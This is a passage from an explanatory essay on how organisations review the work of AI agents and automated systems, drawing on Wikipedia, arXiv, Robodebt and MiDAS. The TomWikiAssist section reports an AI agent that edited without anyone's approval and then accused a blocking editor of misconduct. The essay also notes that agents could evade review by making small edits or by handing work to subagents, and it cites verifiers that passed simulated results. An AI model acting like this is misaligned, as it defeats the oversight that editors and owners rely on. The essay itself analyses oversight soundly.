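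Finding a problem doesn't fix it, either. Fifteen years ago, volunteers had tagged more than 314,000 articles as having no sources. By the start of a drive in early 2026, they had reduced that number to about 39,000, or by around 50 a day, The Signpost (2026) reports. They couldn't have done this with the undo button, because an article that never had a source has no better version to restore.

### Holding edits back in German

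The German-language Wikipedia has used a different system since 2008. When a new or unregistered user edits a page, most readers still see the previous version until an experienced editor approves the change. Approval means only that the edit contains no obvious vandalism, so a well-written hoax can still pass.

Holding newcomers' edits for review protects readers from most crude vandalism, but it also delays every good edit, sometimes for days or weeks. Suppose newcomers make 1,000 edits a day, 50 of them vandalism. If Wikipedia publishes them all and volunteers remove the vandalism after an average of four hours, the vandalism is visible for a total of 200 hours. If Wikipedia holds them all for an average of two days, 950 good edits are missing for a total of 45,600 hours. Holding edits is worthwhile only if an hour of vandalism does more than 228 times as much harm as an hour without a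 good edit. If reviewers approve edits within an hour, the ratio falls to about five.

The ratio also depends on the page. A false accusation in a living person's biography could easily do 228 times as much harm as a missing football result. The English edition therefore holds newcomers' edits for review on a small number of pages that attract trouble, and publishes their edits to other pages immediately. This limits how many edits its reviewers have to approve, and so how long good edits wait.

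### Machine-written pages

Undoing an edit takes almost no effort, but deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. That delay was tolerable when writing a plausible article took an afternoon. A language model can write one in a minute, and patrollers soon began receiving far more bad drafts.

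In August 2025 English Wikipedia let administrators delete machine-written pages without discussion if evidently nobody had checked them. The evidence listed in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* includes leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on," and citations to papers that don't exist or are unrelated, such as beetle research in an article about computer science.

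The rule works best against careless users, since anyone can delete a leftover phrase before publishing. The hardest errors to find are in text that cites real sources. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, which trains new editors, has spot-checked its participants' work since ChatGPT appeared, concentrating on citations. The organisation warns that machine-written text often fails verification, meaning the source exists but doesn't support the sentence. A patroller can discover this only by reading the source.

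Judging by style is quicker but risky. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which people who use language models heavily could tell whether a model had written an article about 90% of the time. Even at that accuracy, most of the articles a patroller tags could be human-written, because machine-written articles are rare. Princeton researchers estimated that they made up about 5% of articles created in August 2024. If a patroller with 90% accuracy judged 1,000 articles at that rate, she would correctly tag 45 of the 50 machine-written ones and wrongly tag 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of her tags would be wrong. That share would be lower if she judged only articles that already looked suspicious, or if the machine-written share has risen since then.

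On 20 March 2026 the English edition went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. Editors were by then "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition had already adopted a broader ban. In September the English edition added a check before publication that warns anyone who pastes text with hidden traces of a chatbot.

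A newer Wikipedia guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, deals with people who have already made hundreds of such edits. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, others may revert that person's edits without reviewing each one, if they fit the same pattern and period. If the person wrote a whole article almost alone, an administrator can delete it after five days unless somebody objects. Anyone may restore the material, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

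If checking one edit takes ten minutes, reviewing 500 takes 83 hours, while reverting them in bulk takes a few minutes. Bulk reverting will also remove some good edits. The guideline leaves the checking to people who want a particular passage back, so passages that nobody misses will go unchecked.

### An agent among the editors

In early March 2026 an AI agent built on Claude began editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. It wrote several new articles, including one on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that new-page patrollers recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI, and an editor blocked the account. The agent then used its discussion page to accuse one of the editors of misconduct.

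According to The Wikipedian, the account began editing in the first week of March, so patrollers needed less than a week to detect it. On its blog, quoted by Gizmodo, the agent said it took "weeks", and that it chose the articles itself and published changes without anyone's approval. Patrollers caught it through its new articles, which join a queue. An agent that only made small changes to existing pages would have avoided that queue.

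Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March ban, worries about volume. An agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Edits at that volume would overload reviewers. The Wikipedian's concern is an agent that works slowly. Wikipedia's older bot rules target high speed and high volume, but an agent can easily edit at a human pace and so might never attract reviewers' attention.

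### What an agent's owner can borrow

The furniture shop's owner could reverse some of her agent's work as easily as Wikipedia's editors reverse an edit. If her stock list keeps every version, she can restore a price at any time. She can't undo a refund or an email this way, and those are where her agent can do the most harm. Even with the stock list, if the agent created a whole catalogue from nothing, she would have no earlier version to restore, like the patrollers who review Wikipedia's new pages.

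An agent's owner could also adopt a change history like Wikipedia's fairly easily. Each entry in Wikipedia's history shows the text before and after a change and the name of the account that made it, while an agent's log often shows only the command. If the owner gave the agent its own account and had the software record each change as a comparison, she could list everything the agent had changed and revert one item without affecting the rest. She could also add a switch like ClueBot NG's, which any trusted employee could use, with almost no effort.

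Thousands of strangers may read a Wikipedia page, and some of them know the subject and want it to be right. The owner can't easily get observers like that. Only she and the customer are likely to see the refund for the damaged lamp. She has 45 other entries to read, and the customer is £360 better off if nobody notices the mistake. A wrong price in the online shop has a better chance of correction because staff and customers see it all day, though customers will complain sooner about a price that is too high than one that is too low. Publishing the customer mailbox would let more people check it, but it would do more harm than the mistaken refund.

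## Choosing what people review and slowing the inflow

The furniture shop's owner can read all 46 entries in her log. If her agent took 46,000 actions a night, she would have to leave most unread, even with a change history as good as Wikipedia's. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas older software mostly needed commands. The owner could pick entries at random, start with those whose review would save the most money, have software check the entries first, or slow the agent down.

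### What a random sample finds

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and a reviewer checks n actions chosen at random. The chance that her sample includes at least one wrong action is

> P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 500 actions, the chance is only 39%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that all is well. For a 95% chance she needs about 3,000, a number she can estimate by dividing three by the error rate.

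| Share of actions that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if she recognises every wrong action she sees. If she recognises 40% of them, a sample of 500 has an 18% chance of revealing an error, and she needs a sample of about 7,500 to raise that chance to 95%.

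A random sample doesn't need to grow with the number of actions the agents take. About 3,000 actions are enough whether the agents took 100,000 or ten million. Random sampling can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

But sampling doesn't catch errors outside the sample. If 100 of 100,000 actions are wrong, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each of 3,000 actions works for 150 hours and finds about three of the errors, leaving about 97 uncorrected. Her estimate of the error rate is also rough, because three errors in a sample of 3,000 are consistent with about 20 to 290 errors in all 100,000 actions, at 95% confidence.

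Sampling works much better for mistakes that an agent repeats. If the agent misreads the refund policy and gets one refund in 20 wrong, checking 59 random refunds will probably reveal the problem, and someone can then search for the other errors. The company should sample small, risky groups separately. If only 200 of the 100,000 actions are large bank transfers, a random sample of 3,000 will include about six.

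Agents don't have to wait while people review a sample of their actions, but the review may catch errors late. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 random actions a day will take ten days on average to find her first error. By then the sender of a mistaken bank debit has lost the right to reverse it.

### Ranking by the loss a review can prevent

A reviewer who wants to undo mistakes, rather than count them, should spend her time where each minute prevents the most harm:

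> Priority = P(wrong) × P(recognised, if wrong) × loss that undoing it prevents ÷ minutes of review

Suppose the shop's owner sits down at nine o'clock with four actions to check, and that she recognises any mistake and can reverse it immediately. The figures are invented. The preventable loss from an action is zero if its reversal window will close before she can finish checking it.

| Agent's action | Chance it is wrong | Preventable loss | Review time | Loss prevented per minute | Undo by |
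|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £400 refund | 10% | £360 | 3 min | £12 | 13:00 |
| New price for a sofa | 10% | £200 | 2 min | £10 | Any time |
| £5,000 supplier payment | 2% | £5,000 | 20 min | £5 | 9:20 |
| Email promising a delivery date | 5% | £0 | 4 min | £0 | Never |

If she works down the list, she opens the supplier payment at 9:05 and can't finish before its window closes, which costs her £100 on average. If she starts with the payment, she finishes all three useful reviews by 9:25. She should therefore use loss per minute to decide which items to review when there isn't time for all of them, and deadlines to decide the order.

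Even then, loss per minute is only a rule of thumb. If she had just 20 minutes and followed the rule, she would review the refund and the sofa, which together save £56 on average. That would leave 15 minutes, which is too short for the payment, and reviewing the payment would have saved £100. This problem matters much less in a long queue of short items.

The email comes last because nobody can recall it, so a review after the fact can't prevent the loss. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists irreversible actions among the cases that most need reliable checks, along with high-stakes actions and agents that have long memories or choose their own tools, but it is describing checks that run while an agent works, when someone can still stop the action. A company that ranked its review queue by stakes alone could easily send people first to large, irreversible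 actions, where they can achieve the least.

The chance that an action is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. If the software rates a type of action as 1% likely to be wrong and the true figure is 20%, those actions go to the bottom of the queue, and reviewers never see the evidence that would correct the estimate. Someone who knows the formula can also keep a fraud small enough to rank low. The company can guard against both problems by reserving part of its review time, perhaps a tenth, for a random sample of all actions.

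Ranking doesn't slow the agents either. The delay falls on the low-ranked items, many of which nobody will ever open.

### An automated first check

Software can also check every action and pass only the suspicious ones to people. The amount of work left for reviewers depends mainly on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the software flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and 2% of the harmless ones.

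| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 |

At three minutes each, people need 104 hours to review the flagged actions, compared with 5,000 hours to review every action. Only 4.3% of the flagged actions are harmful, because there were 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. Still, reviewers see 90 harmful actions in less time than they needed to see three in the random sample. If they recognise 40% of the 90, they catch 36.

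Raising sensitivity to 99% would add only nine flags, all of them for harmful actions. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.4%, the rate Anthropic found for its classifier on ordinary actions by its staff, would cut the workload sharply, to 490 flags and about 25 hours of work. The company could also cut the workload by raising the score at which the software flags an action, but it would then risk repeating US Bank's mistake of basing the threshold on staff numbers.

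The 90% sensitivity is hard to verify. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted commands, but those were clearly dangerous. To check the sensitivity on real actions, people have to look for harmful ones that the software passed. Only ten of the 97,912 passed actions are harmful, so to have a 95% chance of including at least one, reviewers would need to sample about 25,300 actions, which would take roughly 1,270 hours. Checking with planted errors or customer complaints takes far less time, but neither represents every kind of mistake.

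An automatic check usually takes seconds. If it runs after the action, the agents don't wait at all.

### Errors that the agent and its checker share

The calculation assumes that the check finds every kind of error equally well. That is unlikely if the checker is a language model that reads the same documents as the agent. Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful actions are refunds that the agent paid because it misread an ambiguous policy. The checker usually misreads the policy the same way, so it flags only four of those refunds, along with 54 of the other 60 harmful actions. Its real sensitivity is 58%, but a test that used only unrelated errors would put it at 90%.

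Adding a second checker helps much less than it seems to. If two checkers each missed 10% of errors independently, only one error in 100 would get past both, but if they share the misreading, they both miss the same 36 refunds.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of failure in 44 of their 95 failed runs, where a verification step passed something it should have rejected. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In six of these runs, the agents had received a garbled version of the task, so a verifier could approve a good answer to the wrong question.

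Automatic checkers can still be useful. By the study's estimate, an independent checker would have reached the error in 74% of the runs if it used the evidence the agents had ignored, compared with 33% for human review. But a language model made both estimates by reading the logs, and nobody reran the agents with either check in place.

A checker is therefore more useful if it works from different information. For the £400 refund, it could compare the payment with the original order instead of assessing whether the agent's explanation sounds reasonable. Wang and colleagues judged that recording the source of each stored fact was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more runs than for any other remedy. Most of those runs involved invented facts, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected.

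### When the agent rates its own confidence

The easiest automatic check is to ask the agent how sure it is. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested how much human review this saves. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and said how confident it was. Verdicts below a chosen confidence would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand.

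If c is the share of verdicts that stand, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right, then

> Reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of the estimate, at 95% confidence, reached the 76% target.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
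|---|---:|---:|
| Correct without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Sent to a clinician | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest clinician accuracy at which it still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, yet GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to pass the same target. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to how well each system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. Guessing would give 50%, so neither system's confidence is a strong signal. The reliability formula implies that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that skipped review were wrong.

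No clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% right. If they got only 80% right, GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail at its chosen threshold and Sonnet 5 would still pass. Clinicians would also see the cases the systems were least confident about, which may be harder than average. At every threshold the researchers observed, fewer than 90% of the unreviewed verdicts were correct, so no system's estimated reliability could exceed 90%. A hospital that wanted 95% would need more accurate clinicians, or an AI whose confident verdicts were right more often.

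The size of the gap between the two systems is also less certain than its cause. A company can set the threshold only at confidence levels that a system reports, and some systems report very few. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and could pass only by sending every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen was better at ranking its own answers. But Qwen needed review of 62% of cases, against 34% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. The researchers therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

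Employers have a practical reason to test how well an agent's uncertainty matches its mistakes. Over 1,000 cases, these two systems differ by 96 reviews, which is 16 hours of a clinician's time at ten minutes per review.

### Changes that no person approves

In August 2026, VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members about changes to live software. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 32% said they already let some low-risk changes go live without human review if they passed automatic tests, and another 24% were working towards this within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

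The total was 56%, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but support also fell among those people alone, from 88% to 61%. The two groups were self-selected and made up of different people, so the survey is poor evidence that companies in general changed their minds within a month.

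The survey also found that in the previous year, 61% of organisations that test their AI systems before release had at least one system pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. That share could be this high even if such failures are rare. A company that makes 1,000 changes a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one. The figure doesn't show how often the tests were wrong, or whether a person would have noticed the problem.

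Dropping human approval saves time. Automatic tests may finish in minutes, while agents' changes to public software projects typically took hours to merge. But customers will then use changes that nobody has looked at, so whether the time saved is worth the risk depends on how quickly the company can detect and reverse a bad one.

### Pausing agents and holding back their effects

If reviewers still can't keep up, the company can reduce the number of actions. Reid and colleagues' proposal to pause agents when reviewers reach capacity needs a specific limit. The refund team, for example, checks 100 refunds an hour and has an hour to cancel each one. A review and cancellation take up to 20 minutes, so a refund can wait at most 40 minutes before someone opens it. The team starts about 67 reviews in that time, so the software should pause the agents when about 67 refunds are waiting, or somewhat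 earlier if agents finish the refunds they have started. It could restart them when 40 are waiting, so that they don't stop and start with every refund.

If customers request 120 refunds an hour and agents issue only 100, the agents have to sit idle for an average of ten minutes an hour. A queue still grows, but it is now customers waiting for refunds instead of payments waiting for review. After five hours, customers wait an hour longer than usual. In exchange, reviewers can check every refund while the company can still cancel it.

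Pausing slows work far more when people review only flagged actions. In the earlier example, the check flagged one action in 48, so avoiding 20 reviews would mean stopping about 960 actions. Halving the false-positive rate would eliminate nearly half the reviews without stopping any actions.

A company can instead let agents work at full speed but delay the effects. The agent decides on a refund at once, but the payment leaves four hours later unless someone cancels it, like Gmail's undo button with a longer delay. This gives the team more time to catch a mistake but doesn't increase the number of refunds it can review per hour. With 120 refunds an hour, the growing queue uses up the four extra hours in 20 hours. Delay therefore suits a short surge or a team that goes home at five, but it can't fix a permanent overload.

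Every customer with a correct refund also waits the four hours. The company can avoid most of these delays by holding only the actions that the automatic check flags. In the example, 98% of actions would take effect immediately, including the ten harmful ones that the check missed. The company would hold 1,998 harmless actions and 90 harmful ones. If nobody has reviewed a held action when its time runs out, the company has to release it or cancel it.

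### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each person to two submissions a month. The limit was meant to protect the volunteer moderators who screen each paper before it appears. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation tools and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI.

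The cap targeted heavy users. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submitted many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Before the cap, moderators decided for themselves when to limit someone. arXiv had also stopped accepting some types of computer science paper, required new authors to find an endorser, and threatened one-year bans for careless AI-written submissions.

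Submissions to arXiv still rose after the author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% a month that would double submissions in two years. One month of data can't establish the cap's effect, since submissions might have risen faster without it, but the cap didn't reverse the growth.

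One reason may be that the cap limits each person's submissions, not the total. If 20,000 people each submit two papers in a month, arXiv receives 40,000 without anyone breaking the rule. The blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large research groups can take turns. Five co-authors could together submit ten papers a month.

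The number of submissions may also be the wrong measure of the cap's success. If the cap removed 1,000 papers that each took an hour to assess, and 3,000 others arrived that took ten minutes each, submissions would rise by 2,000 but moderators would have 500 fewer hours of work. Moderators' hours and authors' waiting times would be better measures.

The cap slows honest researchers too. Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, even though someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can go from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to be careful, but a good researcher loses half her monthly allowance if a moderator wrongly rejects her paper.

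SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, used a blunter method. From November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI for roughly three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant partly to relieve moderators and partly to give the site time to write a policy. A pause on a whole subject is harder to evade than a limit per person, but it also blocks good papers.

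arXiv's moderators check papers before publication, so a longer queue delays papers but doesn't put bad ones in front of readers. Checking an agent's work afterwards doesn't give that protection, so the agent's owner has more reason to limit the inflow. She also has more control over the agent than arXiv has over its authors. But she would have to set one limit for the whole account. A limit on each agent would have the same gap as arXiv's limit on each submitter, because an agent that had used up its allowance could pass the remaining refunds to a subagent.

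## Robodebt and the cost of undoing decisions in bulk

Until 2015, officers at Australia's welfare agency had time to check only about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year. The agency then automated the work, and by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 notices a week. The scheme, which the press named Robodebt, wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed the government money. The government took almost three years to stop the scheme after the error became public, and some victims will wait until 2028 for compensation.

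### An average that nobody earned

Australians on benefits report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, then part of the Department of Human Services. Their employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year. Before Robodebt, the department had for years compared the two sets of records. When the records disagreed, it picked the files most likely to involve a large overpayment, and an officer reviewed each one. The officer contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more detail. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described this method and its replacement in an overview that the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprints in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

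Robodebt kept the matching and removed the officer:

1. Software compared a person's earnings in the tax records with what she had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, a letter told her to go online and explain why.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights it covered.
4. For each fortnight on benefit, the software worked out what she should have received with that average income, and counted the rest as an overpayment.
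5. The department demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from her current benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. While on benefits, she truthfully reports earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that financial year, so the software divides the total by the year's 26 fortnights and calculates an income of A$1,000 for each. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

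| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---:|---:|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the software assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | – | $50 |

The software calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The department adds the penalty and demands $6,435, although she owes nothing.

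Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had reported that the job ended in December, because the software would then have spread the $26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights. The errors therefore fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight so that these people would get help when they needed it.

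To correct the figure, the woman might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed. The letters left out the compliance team's phone number because the department wanted people to respond online. Many letters also went to old addresses, and the software used averages when people didn't respond. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated this way, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

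If the woman logged on, she would see her employer's name and the sum of $26,000, and she might well confirm them, because both were correct. Nobody warned her that the software would then spread the money over the whole year. However carefully she checked the two details, confirming them produced the same false debt as not responding.

### Fifty times as many cases

At 20,000 notices a week, the department would have sent just over a million a year, 52 times the 20,000 reviews it used to do annually. If an officer needed three hours for each review, 20,000 a year would occupy about 36 full-time officers, and a million would occupy about 1,900. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of that saving was to come from Robodebt and depended on not employing the extra officers.

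The department didn't keep up its initial pace. It carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the later versions of the programme, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The later reviews averaged roughly 6,000 a week, less than a third of the peak but about 16 times the old rate. They made up 81% of the total and came after newspapers had explained what was wrong.

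### Warnings that changed nothing

People detected the problem quickly. Government lawyers had seen it before the scheme began, and outsiders saw it within about three months of the full launch in September 2016.

| Date | Who saw the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy | The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging |
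| December 2016 | Welfare charities and the press | Ministers defended the scheme |
| January 2017 | The manager in charge of the rollout | Her superior dismissed her suggestion |
| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal | The department went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | The department asked for more advice |
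| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

The first warning failed because it never reached the people making the decision. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues as they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It also found corrupt conduct by one other official and cleared four people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. The Commission didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used as evidence in a criminal court.

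The public outcry came over Christmas, when the department's secretary, its chief lawyer and its most senior benefits lawyer were all on leave. The acting secretary, Barry Jackson, had a background in property and procurement, but he rightly asked what gave the department authority to average. A colleague replied two days later that averaging was at least in the policy, and that finding the answer in the legislation was "a very complex job." In the same week Karen Harfield, who was running the rollout, suggested declaring a major incident so that the department could re-examine its assumptions. By her account, her superior angrily told her this wasn't her decision.

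Complaints gave little idea of the scale. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, said in an answer published by the Parliament of Australia that the office received 331 complaints about these debts from November 2016 to March 2017, or about one for every 300 people who had an averaged debt by late January.

The Ombudsman nevertheless opened an investigation, which could have ended the scheme. Instead, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the website, planning and testing. The full report concluded that the system produced accurate debts based on the information available to it, which was true only because the department had stopped collecting better information. For the next two years, ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In April 2019 the Commonwealth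 Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on its recommendations, seven months before the government gave up averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal interpreted the law correctly. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings that Robodebt was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the tribunal addressed averaging in at least 424 cases, or about one for every 2,700 reviews. People who appeal are an unrepresentative sample, as they are on social media, but that hardly mattered here because the rulings rejected the method itself, so even one cast doubt on every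 debt based on an average.

The department recalculated the debts of the people who had won but ignored the tribunal's reasoning. Correcting individual debts without appealing or changing its method let it keep making the same mistakes. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that an appeal would have made the cases public, whereas the tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings. The department tried the same approach in 2019, when a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, took it to the Federal Court. It recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

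A second recipient, Deanna Amato, also sued. The government settled with her in November 2019, 35 months after the charities' warning, and accepted a court declaration that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. Nearly all of this delay belongs to the last of the four factors, the chance that someone undoes a mistake once it is recognised. The people who had recognised the mistake could correct a single debt at most, and those who could stop the scheme didn't want to.

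### Refunding 381,000 people

The old debts remained in place after new ones stopped. The government did not announce that it would undo them until May 2020, six months later, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it was bound to lose a class action. To undo them, the agency had to find every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, across several versions of the programme and income going back to 2010.

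The government then had to decide whether to recalculate the debts. Accurate figures would have required records of fortnightly earnings from up to ten years earlier, which recipients had already struggled to find. If each person's case took two hours, 381,000 cases would keep 460 officers busy for a year. The government instead cancelled all the debts and refunded what people had paid. Some people who had been overpaid kept the money, and nobody knows how many. This was probably still the right choice, because recalculation would have made victims wait longer and prove their earnings again, to recover sums that were often too small to be worth the effort.

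The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people, or just under $2,000 each. It also wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. If it had stopped the scheme at the end of January 2017, roughly 100,000 people would have had averaged debts, about a quarter as many.

The refunds didn't compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. The government settled the class action in November 2020 by agreeing to add $112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest, and paid it out in 2022. In 2023 the Royal Commission published evidence of what officials had known, and some victims went back to court because they no longer thought the settlement was fair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, on terms set out in Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

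The second settlement shows how much administration such a payment needs. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that the agency wrote to eligible people in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online inbox. They had until March 2026 to register, or May at the latest. About 125,000 did, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. The refunds had gone to three times as many people. Not all of those people were necessarily eligible for the settlement, but a scheme that requires people to register will usually miss some who have moved or no longer open letters from the agency.

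Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers running the scheme expect to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment of the harm they suffered. Payments for individual assessments will start in mid-2028. The difference gives some idea of how long recalculating every debt would have taken. Administration may cost up to $60 million, or $480 per claimant, on top of the compensation.

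Even the compensation could have caused new errors, because many claimants still receive benefits, and a payment of several thousand dollars might have counted as income and reduced them. So Parliament had to pass a law exempting the money from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed both houses in about a week in September. Recipients still have to tell the agency if the money changes their bank balance or assets.

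Robodebt has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That figure seems to include debts the government wrote off, since refunds and the two settlements together come to about $1.4 billion. Most of it is therefore money the government had no right to. The real loss to taxpayers is what the government spent on the settlements, the lawyers, and the staff who ran the scheme and then dismantled it.

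### What money could not restore

Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and their mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission. Others went without food. ACOSS (2026), the umbrella body for Australia's welfare charities, also mentions people who sold assets or borrowed money to pay debts they didn't owe. Someone who sold her car in 2017 to pay $2,000 got the money back three years later, but by then she might have lost a job she could reach only by car.

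The time to reverse a demand for money is therefore much shorter than the payment records suggest. The government could cancel a debt at any time, and it was still able to refund people years later. But it could prevent the harm to a person only by cancelling the debt before she acted on the letter or despaired over it, which in many cases probably meant within days or weeks.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

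The US state of Michigan had made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that searched unemployment claims for fraud. When an employer's records seemed to conflict with a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over a longer period, in its case three months. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

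The state's unemployment agency later went back over the 62,784 fraud findings it had made up to August 2015.

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, about 70% of the fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was 44% in cases with human involvement, roughly half the rate in cases without it. This suggests that people helped, although they may have received different kinds of case. But a 44% error rate is still indefensible, and a person's involvement did not make a finding safe to rely on.

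Michigan re-examined its cases instead of cancelling them all, which makes sense for fraud, since some claimants had lied. But the reviews took until 2017, and victims had to fight in court for years to establish that they could claim damages. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

### Whether more reviewers would have helped

Most of the evidence suggests that Robodebt had little to do with review capacity. The rule was unlawful, and officials ignored the people who told them so. The online system worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, but the averaging continued. Staff who checked a debt against the department's rules would have approved it, because it followed them. Reviewers of an AI agent's refunds would do no better if they checked them against a policy that was itself wrong.

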